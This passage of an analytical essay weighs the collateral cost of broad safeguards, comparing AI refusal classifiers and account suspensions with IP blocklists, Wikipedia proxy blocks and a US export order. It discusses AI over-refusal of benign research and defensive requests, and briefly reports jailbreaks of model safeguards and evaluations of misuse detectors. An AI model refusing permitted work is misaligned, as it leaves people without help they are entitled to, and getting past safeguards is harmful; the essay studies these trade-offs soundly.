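At 20 requests each, 5,000 blocked requests amount to 250 people who can't use the model, while everyone else thinks the safeguards are faultless. Mike Famulare, a disease modeller who reported a fallback in essentially every session, appears to be one such user. This is one user's report of one fault, but an account like his would barely change a company-wide average.

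Average improvements can mislead in the same way. If professional researchers accounted for 15% of biology fallbacks before August, and the new classifier stopped interrupting everyone else, fallbacks would drop by 85% with no improvement for researchers. The actual change may be similar, since Anthropic said that people with everyday health questions, students and clinicians would see fewer fallbacks, but that virology, toxicology and molecular design would continue to trigger them.

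The evidence on subjects is fairly strong, because outsiders can test them. Besides the GPQA result, *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* gives figures for Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of tasks for AI agents. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, 17.6% of those on which the safeguards diverted it to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. If the overall score is a simple average across tasks, the diverted share was

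(22.8 − 22.0) / (22.8 − 17.6) ≈ 15%.

That is three times the ceiling Anthropic gave for ordinary sessions. The benchmark's tasks are probably harder and more technical than most people's requests, but so is the work that customers pay to use the strongest model for.

Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's classifiers fired consistently across all its tests of hacking ability, so the model performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. The company counts this as a success because the tests involve building working attacks. But the safeguards also stop people who want to understand an attack. An automated attacker run by Gray Swan, a security company, extracted useful information on two of 100 dual-use questions. A security teacher who simply asked the questions would presumably do no better.

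Anthropic also measured how often each model's safeguards would block defensive cybersecurity work. It sampled real cybersecurity sessions from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1's safeguards would have blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's, but more than Opus 5's or Sonnet 5's.

This comes closer to a real false-positive rate than any benchmark does, because the requests came from customers at work. But Opus 4.7 had drawn complaints about its own safeguards, so some defenders had probably stopped asking it for help, and the sample would miss their requests. The grading model may also have left out legitimate sessions that looked ambiguous, which are the ones a classifier is most likely to get wrong.

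Evidence about professions is weaker and comes mainly from complaints, such as those from Famulare and the immunologist Derya Unutmaz. Osmani, a software developer, had a request downgraded for what looks like a statistical task, building a calculator for data from phase II and III clinical trials. This suggests that the classifier affects people who only handle biological data as well as those who work in laboratories. But complaints come from people with the time and confidence to post them, so they can't be used to estimate what share of epidemiologists, for example, has the problem.

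There is even less evidence on whether blocking varies by language, apart from the complaints that Opus 4.7 blocked prompts in Russian. Anthropic tests its models in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian, but reports one combined rate for benign prompts. For Fable 5.1 without a system prompt the rate was zero, so it must have been zero in every language. On Claude.ai it was 0.34%. If each language had the same number of prompts, that could mean 0.34% in all seven, or 2.4% in one and zero in the other six. These tests also leave out the classifiers, which could block more benign prompts in some languages than in others.

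By comparison, researchers have mapped how exposure to IP address blocks varies by country, because anyone with enough web traffic can estimate how many people share an address.

### What outsiders can't count

Li and Freeman could compare catch rates with false-positive rates because they had Facebook's traffic and its labels for abusive accounts. A similar study of AI safeguards would need the requests a classifier blocked and a sample of those it allowed. Independent experts could then judge which blocks were mistakes, by their own standard as well as the provider's.

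Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and similar models for 30 days, partly to identify false positives. Giving outsiders access to it would raise a privacy problem, because the conversations include medical questions and companies' private code. Anthropic already has language models grade some of its traffic in a way that preserves users' privacy, and an outside auditor could perhaps use the same method. But the auditor would also need to check the grader's judgements against those of human experts, who would have to read at least some of the conversations.

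Without anyone reading a conversation, a provider could count and publish how many users had at least one block in a month, and how many had blocks in most of their sessions. Claburn cites an estimate of 18 to 30 million Claude users worldwide. If one in 1,000 of them had a block in every session, that would be 18,000 to 30,000 people. Assuming they used Claude as often as everyone else, they would add only about 0.1 percentage points to the share of sessions with a fallback.

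The effect on each of these people is harder to measure. Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, gives a rough idea of the loss in performance. Kelly reports that Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% with its normal safeguards and 60.9% with looser safeguards for vetted users, so the stricter safeguards caused about one task in twenty to fail. The figures from Agents' Last Exam suggest a similar loss on each diverted task, though the diverted tasks may also have been harder.

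A benchmark can't measure what a failed task would have been worth, or whether the person could have finished it another way. A student who gets a slightly worse explanation of photosynthesis loses very little. An epidemic modeller may have to rewrite the request, move the project to another company's model or give up on using AI for it. Each case would appear in Anthropic's figures as one session with a fallback.

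## When one user's misuse costs a whole group its access

A classifier blocks individual requests, but AI providers also suspend accounts, and one account can serve thousands of unrelated users. Many people use a model through an app, which sends their requests to the provider through an application programming interface (API). The app may have 10,000 users, but the provider receives all their requests from a single customer. This is the closest AI equivalent to a public IP address shared through CGNAT.

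### OpenAI's rule for its cyber models

OpenAI's developer page *Cybersecurity checks* covers GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber, whose cybersecurity capabilities the company rates "High" and "Critical". Automated systems monitor each customer's traffic for suspicious activity. If the activity passes a threshold, OpenAI may revoke access to these models for up to seven days.

Developers who use OpenAI's models can send a "safety identifier", a code that stands for one end user, with each request. If they do, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Otherwise, it may suspend the developer's whole organisation, which cuts off everyone who uses the model through it.

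With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced a more general rule that currently targets risky biology and chemistry. An organisation that repeatedly crosses the risk threshold gets errors and a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually a week, the whole organisation loses access to GPT-5. OpenAI can instead block a single user's identifier when it is highly confident of a violation, but says it can't currently unblock one. A user it blocks by mistake could therefore be worse off than if it had temporarily suspended the whole organisation, although everyone else is better off.

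Anthropic also counts misuse per customer. It links its warnings to violations across a customer's "entire API account", according to its help page on warnings and appeals.

### An app with 10,000 users

Suppose 10,000 programmers use an app that checks their code for security flaws, and one of them asks it for malware often enough to cross OpenAI's threshold. If the app sends no user identifiers and OpenAI suspends the developer's organisation, the suspension affects the offender and 9,999 innocent users. The developer could keep the app running by switching to a model that the suspension doesn't cover, but that model would probably be worse at finding flaws. If the app does send identifiers, OpenAI can suspend the offender alone.

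Larger apps are more likely to have an offender. If each user independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of crossing the threshold in a given month, the chance that at least one of n users does so is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^n.

| Users | Chance of an offender in a month | Innocent users who lose access if there is one |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 60 | 0.06% | 59 |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 9,999 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 99,999 |

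At these rates, a company with 60 users could expect one suspension about every 140 years, while an app with 100,000 users would face one in most months.

The risk depends on the thresholds, which OpenAI's documentation doesn't give. The table assumes that one user's suspicious requests are enough, however large the app. If the threshold is instead a share of the app's traffic, one offender among 10,000 users would have to be extremely active to reach it, and small apps would be at greater risk than large ones. Such a threshold would also miss many offenders in large apps, as Li and Freeman's 10% rule did at crowded IPv4 addresses.

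There is a reasonable case for keeping the wider suspension available. Without it, a developer could ignore misuse without consequences. A criminal could also register as a developer, invent thousands of users, and move to a new identifier whenever OpenAI blocked one. OpenAI therefore expects developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, and warns that repeated violations can still lead to the organisation losing access.

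Blocklist operators make a similar argument about incentives, but it is stronger here because a developer, unlike an internet provider's innocent customers, has a contract with OpenAI, can receive warnings directly, and can remove an offending user. But the argument depends on the developer getting a useful warning, and the app's other users still have no say in how well the developer polices the app.

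### How Wikipedia handles shared proxies

Wikipedia had this problem long before AI providers did. It lets people edit without an account, and for most of its history it identified those editors only by IP address. In late 2006 its administrators began blocking an address that was producing a lot of spam, which Qtel, Qatar's only internet provider, used for the whole country's traffic. People in Qatar could still read Wikipedia but were blocked from editing at least four times in about two months, according to AP's *Wikipedia Blocks Posts from Qatar* (2007). The Jerusalem Post's *Wikipedia blocks Qatar uses 4 times since November* quoted a user who wrote that "a country is not a person" in response to the blocking.

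Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's founder, denied that the site had banned a country. According to Firstpost, he said that administrators had blocked one address for less than 12 hours. He was right about their decision, but it affected far more people than they intended, though not everyone in Qatar. *In the news* (2007), from Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, The Signpost, explains that the block covered only people without accounts and that Qtel's mobile customers used a different proxy. At first the block also prevented people from creating an account, the obvious way around it.

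A proxy can avoid the problem by adding a line called X-Forwarded-For, which contains the original address, to each request it passes on. Suppose a school's proxy at 198.51.100.20 passes on an edit from a computer at 203.0.113.7. The extra line lets Wikipedia block 203.0.113.7 while everyone else at the school keeps editing. Without it, Wikipedia receives only the proxy's address and can block only the whole school.

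But anyone can write such a line, so a vandal could use a false address to escape a block or to get somebody else blocked. So rob, who asked for the feature, proposed that administrators mark certain addresses as known proxies, and that the software use the forwarded address only for requests from those proxies. This would also stop vandals from escaping a block by switching between known proxies, so it could catch more vandals as well as spare other users.

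People still have to maintain the arrangement. Zscaler, a security company that routes its clients' web traffic through its own servers, may have more than 50,000 users behind a single server. Wikimedia's engineers added the affected Zscaler ranges to the trusted list around 5 January 2022. In March, Sirisha.shanmugam (2022) reported on Zscaler's behalf that customers still couldn't edit. An engineer replied that joining the list does not lift existing blocks, and that Zscaler would have to request their removal separately.

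Some proxies also forward a private address, such as 10.1.0.5, which is useless outside their own network because many other networks use the same one. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Allow blocking private (internal) IPs passed by X-Forwarded-For*, an open request on Wikimedia's public task list, asks for a way to block a private address only when it comes through a particular proxy. According to the request, several of the proxies with this problem belong to schools. Mobile networks are even harder to handle, because a CGNAT doesn't add an X-Forwarded-For line and couldn't insert one into an encrypted connection.

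In November 2025, English Wikipedia introduced another identifier, which doesn't depend on the proxy. People who edit without logging in now get a temporary account with a name such as "~2025-01234-78" (Bri, Soni and Oltrepier, 2025, *Temporary accounts go live and WMF board member self-suspends*). Wikimedia Phabricator's *Follow-up investigation of temporary accounts deployment on large wikis* compared 30 days before the change with 30 days after on English Wikipedia and three other large sites. Administrators placed a significantly smaller share of their blocks on IP addresses, while the total number of blocks did not change significantly. They had apparently started blocking temporary accounts where they would once have blocked addresses.

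This is encouraging evidence that administrators will block more narrowly when they can. However, the comparison doesn't show how many bystanders kept their access or how many vandals returned under a new name. A vandal can get a new temporary account by deleting the browser cookie that the old one depends on.

### What it takes to block one person

Wikipedia has to trust the proxy to forward a user's true address, and OpenAI has to trust the developer to give each person one identifier. A request can pass through several intermediaries. Vercel, for example, runs a gateway between developers and AI providers that passes on user identifiers if the developer supplies them. If any company in the chain omits or changes the identifier, the provider may be able to act only against the group.

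The identifier must also stay the same across requests. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises developers to derive it from a username or email address, or to use a session ID for people who haven't logged in. An offender can often get a new session ID by starting a new session, so blocking one may achieve little. Requiring people to log in makes the identifier more durable, and OpenAI notes that asking for a credit card or identity card reduces the risk further.

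Each of these steps takes away some of users' privacy. OpenAI tells developers to hash the username or email address, which turns it into a string of characters that is hard to reverse. But anyone who already has a list of email addresses can hash them the same way and look for matches, unless the developer adds a secret value before hashing. Even if nobody learns the user's name, a stable identifier connects everything that person asks through the app. That loss of privacy could be serious for someone asking about an illness or a crime, though a programmer checking code may not care.

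Wikipedia's temporary accounts hide IP addresses from the public, but authorised users can see them when investigating abuse. Open Terms Archive's *Wikipedia clarifies rules for accessing and disclosing temporary account IP addresses* explains that these users must not publicly connect an account to its address when giving the reason for a block. This is a good compromise for a website that deals with its editors directly. An AI provider whose models run inside other companies' apps, however, has to rely on each developer to protect the link between an identifier and a name.

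OpenAI recommends that developers include an identifier for each user but does not require it. A developer who leaves identifiers out saves a little work but puts every user at risk of losing access because of one user's misuse, and those users have no practical way to find out about the risk in advance.

### Companies that lost access

Each member of a company workspace normally has a separate login, so the provider can suspend one person, but it may still suspend everyone. Anthropic tells members that their organisation may be "on hold" because of unusual activity even if their own accounts are in good standing.

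In April 2026 Belo, an Argentine financial technology company, lost access to more than 60 Claude accounts at once. Anthropic emailed the company that it had violated the usage policy but did not explain how, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026). Patricio Molina, a Belo executive quoted by NDTV, complained on X that employees had lost the conversation histories, custom skills and software integrations they used in their work. Belo regained access after 15 hours, and the only apparent explanation for the suspension was a false positive.

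The OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026), an entry in an AI incident database, also calls the suspension a false positive. An AI system wrote the entry's text, so it adds little to the press reports. Tom's Hardware could not tell whether Anthropic had restored the accounts on its own initiative or because Molina's complaint had spread widely. If publicity prompted Anthropic to act, a company with fewer followers might have waited longer.

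The Belo case shows that an error can shut out a whole company, but it doesn't show that one member's misuse did so. *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, an anonymous post by alpinisme, describes another suspension, which affected about 70 people at an agricultural technology company. Each received an email that seemed to be about them personally, and alpinisme checked their own recent activity for a cause before learning that all their colleagues had received the same message. The company's separately billed API account kept working, but its administrators could no longer see the bills. Nobody has confirmed the story, and alpinisme never learned the reason for the ban.

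The post also argues against banning an organisation for one person's behaviour, because a disgruntled employee or a careless intern could then get the whole business cut off. This objection is strong when the provider can suspend that person instead. An organisation-wide ban makes more sense if the administrators are involved, or if a criminal has taken over the account and can create new members. Even then, the provider could warn the administrators of an established company before cutting off all its staff, unless the danger was immediate.

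### The US order of June 2026

The largest group to lose access to an AI model because of a dispute about misuse was everyone using Claude Fable 5. Anthropic received a letter from the US government at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June 2026, three days after the model's release. The government ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter.

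The order was formally a licence requirement, but it worked as a ban because it took effect at once. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had signed an "is-informed" letter, which the department uses to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports. Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, could have access to either model, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

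Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off access to the models for all users, including Americans. Amazon's cloud service, which also offered the models, said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. Older Claude models stayed available.

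The restriction grew at each stage:

| Stage | People concerned |
|---|---|
| One of the order's legal grounds | Military-intelligence users in countries of concern, including China and Russia |
| The order itself | All foreign nationals, anywhere |
| Anthropic's response | All users |

Anthropic cut off Americans because it couldn't tell them apart from foreign users, much as OpenAI may suspend a whole app when it can't identify the offender. But with a perfect nationality check, every foreign customer would still have lost access to the models, so the government's decision blocked most of the innocent users.

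The government acted after learning of the Amazon researchers' method for getting past Fable 5's safeguards. If it believed that the method gave hostile states a powerful new way to attack computer systems, it had good reason to act quickly. Anthropic replied that such a narrow method did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Claburn cited a far lower estimate, but either number would make this an enormous block. The company accepted that a government should be able to stop unsafe releases if it follows a transparent process set out in law.

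The order's breadth is difficult to defend. Commerce usually sends such letters to restrict exports to specific parties, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Mayer Brown thought the models' reported abilities gave the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but knew of no precedent for using that concern to require a licence for every foreign person regardless of country or purpose.

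It also questioned whether remote access to a model counts as an export at all. In three advisory opinions issued between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department had treated remote use of cloud software as outside its export controls. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power to control remote access, which suggests the department may not have had it already. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

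On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the controls on Mythos 5 only. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Lutnick said that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) said it was unclear what Anthropic had changed, particularly about access by foreign nationals. The company had announced its new classifier, but no way to tell foreign users from American ones.

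### Unsupported countries and Russian passports

Even without an emergency order, AI providers also exclude some countries. Anthropic's published list of supported countries does not include Russia or China. The company may ban people who create accounts from unsupported locations, regardless of how they use the model.

Some people in Russia who had used Claude through VPNs, which hide a user's location, began reporting account blocks on 1 October 2026, according to The Moscow Times' *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* (2026). One said he had paid $200 a month for more than a year. In its emails, Anthropic referred to suspicious signals of a rule violation. The blocks were not mistakes by Anthropic's standard, because these users had bypassed a published restriction, even if they had done nothing dangerous with the model.

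Later that month, Russians living abroad complained that Anthropic had banned them immediately after an identity check. The check, by a company called Persona, required a face scan and a photograph of an identity document. One man said he was living on a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Anthropic does offer Claude. He had paid for his subscription two days before the ban, according to Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026). People with Russian documents in Georgia and Armenia described similar bans.

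Anthropic's regional policy doesn't mention citizenship, and the company has not confirmed that nationality caused the bans, as Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) also reported. A user might have opened the account in Russia before moving, or done something else that triggered both the check and the ban. The user in Georgia received an email saying that automated systems had found many signals of a policy violation and that staff had reviewed them.

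If nationality was the cause, the identity checks made the loss of access worse for these innocent users. In June, Anthropic had cut off everyone because it couldn't check passports. A provider that can check them could spare its own country's citizens under a similar order, but it could also exclude innocent foreigners who live in a supported country. Someone who moves to New Zealand is no longer affected by an IP block on their home country, but a nationality check could still exclude them. However, the evidence for a simple nationality rule is mixed, because Meduza also found that some people with Chinese passports had passed the check.

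## When a broad block is worth its cost

Whether the measure is an IP block, a classifier or an account suspension, the operator compares the harm it prevents with the loss to the innocent people it affects.

Suppose a unit of blocking contains n benign users and m abusers. Each benign user loses d if the operator blocks the unit, and each abuser does harm h if the operator doesn't. The block prevents only a share e of that harm, because some abusers will move to another address, reword the request or use another company's model. If all of these cover the same period, such as a day, the block is worth imposing when

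e·m·h > n·d.

Let p be the share of users who are abusive, m/(m + n). Dividing both sides by m + n gives e·p·h > (1 − p)·d, and solving for p gives the break-even share:

p > d / (d + e·h).

For example, suppose a spammer would do $20 of damage in a day, a block would prevent half of it, and losing access for the day costs each benign user 50 cents. The block breaks even when 0.50 / (0.50 + 10), or 4.8%, of the users at an address are spammers. It is therefore worth blocking an address shared by one spammer and 15 other customers, where 6.3% of the users are abusive, but not one shared by a spammer and 255 others, where only 0.4% are.

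The formula also works backwards. An operator who blocks a unit in which a share p of users are abusive is acting as if e·h were at least (1 − p)/p times d:

| What the operator blocks | Share of abusers | Least e·h that justifies it |
|---|---:|---:|
| An address just at the 10% threshold in the Facebook simulation | 10% | 9 × d |
| An address with one abuser among 256 customers | 0.4% | 255 × d |
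| A network that just meets UCEPROTECT's Level 3 rule, as Intra2net describes it | 0.2% | 499 × d |
| An app with one offender among 10,000 users | 0.01% | 9,999 × d |

The UCEPROTECT row assumes one user per address. Each of these ratios could be reasonable, depending on the abuse being blocked. Someone who guesses passwords to steal from bank accounts may well do more than 255 times the harm that one customer suffers by losing a website for a day, but someone who sells fake likes probably doesn't.

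### Why the average misleads

Most operators are choosing between a narrow rule and a wider one, so they need to know what the wider rule adds. In the example of a service with a million users, based on Li and Freeman's Facebook data, switching from the 10% rule for IPv4 addresses to blocking on any abuse blocks about 48 more benign users for each extra abuser caught. The change is therefore worthwhile only if e·h is more than about 48 times d.

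The average for the wider rule is lower, at 41 benign users per abuser, because it includes the abusers whom the narrow rule would have caught anyway at a cost of only 1.6 benign users each. An operator who relies on the average can make the wrong choice. Suppose e·h is 45 times d, and count everything in units of d:

| Rule for IPv4 addresses | Harm prevented | Loss to benign users | Net benefit |
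|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Block if over 10% abusive | 43,650 | 1,584 | 42,066 |
| Block on any abuse | 296,100 | 268,290 | 27,810 |

The wider rule is better than no block, since 45 is more than 41, but it is 14,256 units worse than the narrow rule because blocking each extra abuser does 48 units of harm and prevents only 45.

The average is even more misleading for IPv6. Blocking every /64 with any abuse affects 4.2 benign users per abuser on average. Compared with the 10% rule for the same ranges, it stops only 140 more abusers and affects 6,930 more benign users, or about 50 benign users for each additional abuser. For full IPv6 addresses, the average is 6.2 and the marginal figure is about 68.

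Comparing two thresholds is still crude, because the IPv4 addresses that only the wider rule blocks include some where one account in eleven is abusive and others where one in ten thousand is. If e·h is 45 times d, the break-even share of abusive accounts is 1/46, or 2.2%, and the best threshold is close to that, provided that each address's future users resemble its current ones.

The value of e·h also depends on an operator's other defences. Facebook detected most abusive accounts within a day, so a block could prevent only the abuse they would have committed before then. A small forum without such detection might gain much more from the same block.

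### The same calculation for refusals

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, did a similar calculation for AI models. They attached a blank image to written requests without changing the text. On three of the four commercial models they tested, the image raised refusals of harmless but alarming-sounding questions by 23 to 51 percentage points. It also reduced harmful answers to a matched set of dangerous requests by 5 to 18 points. They wrote the break-even condition as

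k* = ((1 − π)/π) × (rise in benign refusals / fall in harmful answers),

where π is the share of requests that are harmful. The extra refusals pay only if one more harmful answer is at least k* times as bad as one more refusal of a benign request. This is the marginal ratio again, with requests in place of people.

The second factor was between 2.8 and 6.8 for the three models. For the IPv4 rules, the corresponding figure is the rise in the share of benign users hit divided by the rise in the share of abusers caught, which is 0.48. If 1% of requests were harmful, the blank image would cause about 280 to 670 refusals of benign requests for each harmful answer it prevented. This unintended trade is far worse than that of the wider IPv4 rule.

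These ratios are rough. The researchers declined to turn the results into a single exchange rate because the image prevented only 5 to 18 harmful answers per 100 requests, and the smallest of these reductions could be chance. The value of π is also unknown. It should be the share of harmful requests among those that sound alarming, since the image hardly affected ordinary questions on most of the models. That share is presumably much higher than the share of harmful requests in all traffic.

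### When the worst case is a catastrophe

Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries when it launched Fable 5 because misuse could be catastrophic. In the formula, a catastrophe makes h so large that the break-even share falls almost to zero. Researchers have tried to estimate h.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates that, without new AI capabilities, the chance of a lone attacker or very small group starting an epidemic with an engineered virus is 0.15% a year. The chance rises to 1.0% if AI enables another 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps attackers plan. Righetti puts the difference at 12,000 expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion. These figures are based on the number of people with the necessary skills, the share who would avoid being caught, the share who would try, the chance that an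 attack spreads, and the likely deaths. They are very uncertain, and the 90% range for annual deaths in the AI scenario is 1,200 to 305,000.

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked a larger group of 46 experts and 22 skilled forecasters about the risk of any human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. With safeguards against jailbreaks and a legal duty for DNA suppliers to screen their customers and orders, the estimate fell back to 0.4%.

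Together, these measures would remove about nine tenths of the added risk, which gives a rough estimate of e for the whole package. It is unclear how much of that reduction comes from the AI safeguards. The two studies share an author and rely on similar judgements, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems.

Suppose Righetti's estimate of $100 billion is right and a block on biology prevents half of that harm. If the service has 20 million users, the block prevents more harm than it causes as long as they lose less than $2,500 each a year on average. If the harm were a hundredth as large, the limit would still be $25. Most people seldom ask about biology, and those who do still get an answer from an older model, so blocking the whole subject is probably worthwhile.

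Unfortunately, almost any other block passes the same test. Withdrawing the model might pass it too, since users could go back to the previous one. Anthropic released Fable 5, so it evidently didn't accept that conclusion.

Choosing between a wide block and a very wide one requires an estimate of how much more harm the wider one prevents. Suppose the extra width costs those 20 million users another $10 a year each, or $200 million in all. The share of the harm that it must prevent depends on how much is at stake:

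| Expected harm per year | Extra share the wider block must prevent |
|---:|---:|
| $10 billion | 2% |
| $100 billion | 0.2% |
| $1 trillion | 0.02% |

Probably no test could measure a difference of 0.2%, let alone 0.02%. The possibility of catastrophic misuse is therefore a good reason to have a block, but it is little help in deciding how wide the block should be.

Anthropic later narrowed its biology classifier, removing most biology-related fallbacks. It said it had verified that harmful and dual-use research content would still "generally trigger" the new version, but gave no catch rate for either version. If the new classifier stops just as much harm, most of the earlier fallbacks were unnecessary by August, though Anthropic had needed several weeks to develop the alternative. If it stops slightly less, Anthropic accepted some extra risk to spare benign users. Either could be reasonable,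 but outsiders can't tell which happened without the catch rates.

### Comparing detectors without a price on harm

An operator can sometimes avoid estimating h. Suppose two detectors catch the same share c of abusers but stop different shares of benign users, f₁ and f₂. The net benefit of each is

c·e·m·h − f·n·d.

Subtracting one from the other cancels the first term and leaves (f₁ − f₂)·n·d. The detector with fewer false positives is therefore better however much harm an abuser could cause. Even a catastrophic worst case does not justify using a less precise detector when an equally effective and more precise one is available.

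Detectors are usually easier to compare at a fixed false-positive rate. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) explains that an operator can set a threshold using benign traffic alone. If staff can review 2% of harmless sessions, for example, the operator sets each detector to flag that share and then tests which one catches more misuse. The operator doesn't need to know how common misuse is. A detector that gives its highest possible score to 3% of harmless sessions can't meet the 2% limit, because any threshold that flags anything will flag all of those sessions.

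Anthropic came close to making this comparison for its January 2026 classifiers, reporting how often each version refused production traffic and how often testers found serious weaknesses in it. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and made about 198,000 attempts. They found no single technique that made the model answer all eight target questions in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. Anthropic called this version the most robust of those it compared, and it refused only 0.05% of production traffic.

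It is hard to establish that two catch rates are equal. If a detector stops all of 300 independent attacks, its true miss rate could still be as high as 1%, because a detector that misses 1% of attacks has about a 5% chance of stopping 300 in a row. A possible difference of one percentage point hardly matters when h is small, but it could outweigh any difference in false positives when h is catastrophic.

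Catch rates also change with the data. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), one neural network detector had a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, but it caught only 68% of those in the test set. Real attackers would lower the rate further, since they can keep trying until something works and then share the method.

False-positive rates have a similar weakness, because they depend on which harmless sessions are tested. Another detector in the same work flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of those chosen to be difficult. With attacks making up 2% of the data, 11.7% of its alerts were correct when all the harmless sessions were ordinary, and 3.9% when all were difficult. A classifier that looks more precise on the public's everyday questions could still wrongly flag more of the questions virologists ask.

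Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, suggest estimating the effort an attack requires instead of relying on a single catch rate. In their proposal:

1. Testers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many they get and how long it takes.
2. The developer adds the time an attacker would lose by having to replace banned accounts.
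3. Experts estimate how much time would-be attackers are willing to spend, and how likely they are to succeed after spending it.
4. The developer combines these to estimate the risk with no AI assistant, with an unprotected one, and with a protected one.

The results would give an estimate of e, because they show how much of the AI's added risk the safeguards remove. A developer could repeat the exercise for a wide classifier and a very wide one. But the method depends on testers being well motivated, having similar resources to individual attackers, and being more capable than them on average. The worked example also covers only novices with less than $30,000, so it wouldn't give a value of e for states or organised groups. The method is the most promising way to choose a width, although the result would probably depend mostly on experts' guesses about how patient attackers are.

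### How far the two cases differ

An IP block denies people service because of what others at their address did, while a classifier blocks a request because of its own content. This makes the classifier fairer and gives innocent users some control. Someone whose question triggers a block can reword it or leave out an alarming file, but a customer behind a CGNAT can't choose who shares their address.

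The difference is smaller in practice. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, adding a blank image to the same borderline questions raised one model's refusals from 12% to 63%. Scale Labs rewrote security requests that models had refused, removing statements that the work was authorised, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Explaining that they had permission apparently made defenders more likely to be refused. A deliberate safety margin also stops some almost certainly harmless questions from students because somebody else might ask something similar for a bad reason, much as a CGNAT customer is blocked for a neighbour's actual misconduct.

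The severity of the worst case is a stronger reason to accept broad AI blocks, but only for some subjects. Spam does a little damage many times over, so an operator who blocks too narrowly will soon notice and can widen the block. Nobody can safely tune a biological weapons classifier by waiting to see what gets through. That risk doesn't justify blocking routine debugging or suspending a whole company over one ambiguous request.

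A severe worst case matters only if the block prevents it. After the Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic found that even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 could produce the same demonstration of an attack. For that task e was close to zero, so the break-even share was close to 100%, but Anthropic still blocked it. Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. One of the scale's four criteria is how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models. That is roughly a measure of e, and it would also help decide what a classifier should block.

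The availability of substitutes can make a block better or worse. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, modelled what happens when a developer restricts a dual-use AI model and others look for an equivalent. If attackers find one at a constant rate λ, the chance that an attacker still lacks one after t years is e^(−λt), where e is the mathematical constant 2.718. Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders:

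| Time since the restriction | Attackers still without an equivalent | Defenders still without one |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 year | 39% | 50% |
| 2 years | 15% | 25% |

With these assumed rates, the restriction hampers defenders for longer than attackers. Commey points out that it can still be worthwhile, because opportunistic attackers may have almost no other way to get the capability. The model compares ways of releasing AI systems, but the argument also applies to a classifier. Blocking defenders also makes d larger than it might appear from the formula, because when an epidemic modeller loses access, other people lose some protection.

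Abusers can often get around an IP block more easily than innocent users can. A spammer can rent new addresses or use hijacked computers, while an innocent customer may have access to only one internet provider. A biology student blocked by Fable 5 immediately gets an answer from an older model and can also try a competitor. The typical AI block therefore harms benign users less than an IP listing that many websites share, though these alternatives help less when a specialist needs the best model.

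A good classifier is also harder to get around than a single-address block. Abusers can often escape the address block by changing address, but Anthropic's testers found no general way past its January classifiers. This makes e larger for the AI block, at least against people who have no comparable model elsewhere. It also weakens the case for an extra-wide margin, since the main reason to widen an IP block is that a narrow one is easy to escape.

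Whether an operator chooses a sensible width depends partly on how much its own mistakes hurt it. A blocklist operator loses little by blocking innocent users, because they aren't its customers. An AI provider that blocks benign requests annoys paying customers, so it has a stronger reason to fix false positives. But it would suffer only part of the harm from an epidemic, and in Commey's model, a developer weighs its profit against only its own share of the harm. Commercial pressure could therefore make a provider's blocks too narrow for society's good.

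Providers can also face pressure to block too much. Pan (2026), an engineer who writes about AI products, argues that filters tend to become too strict because harmful answers turn up in screenshots and official inquiries, while blocked users just leave. Both pressures seem real, and whichever is stronger, how broadly a provider chooses to block is poor evidence of what is best for everyone.

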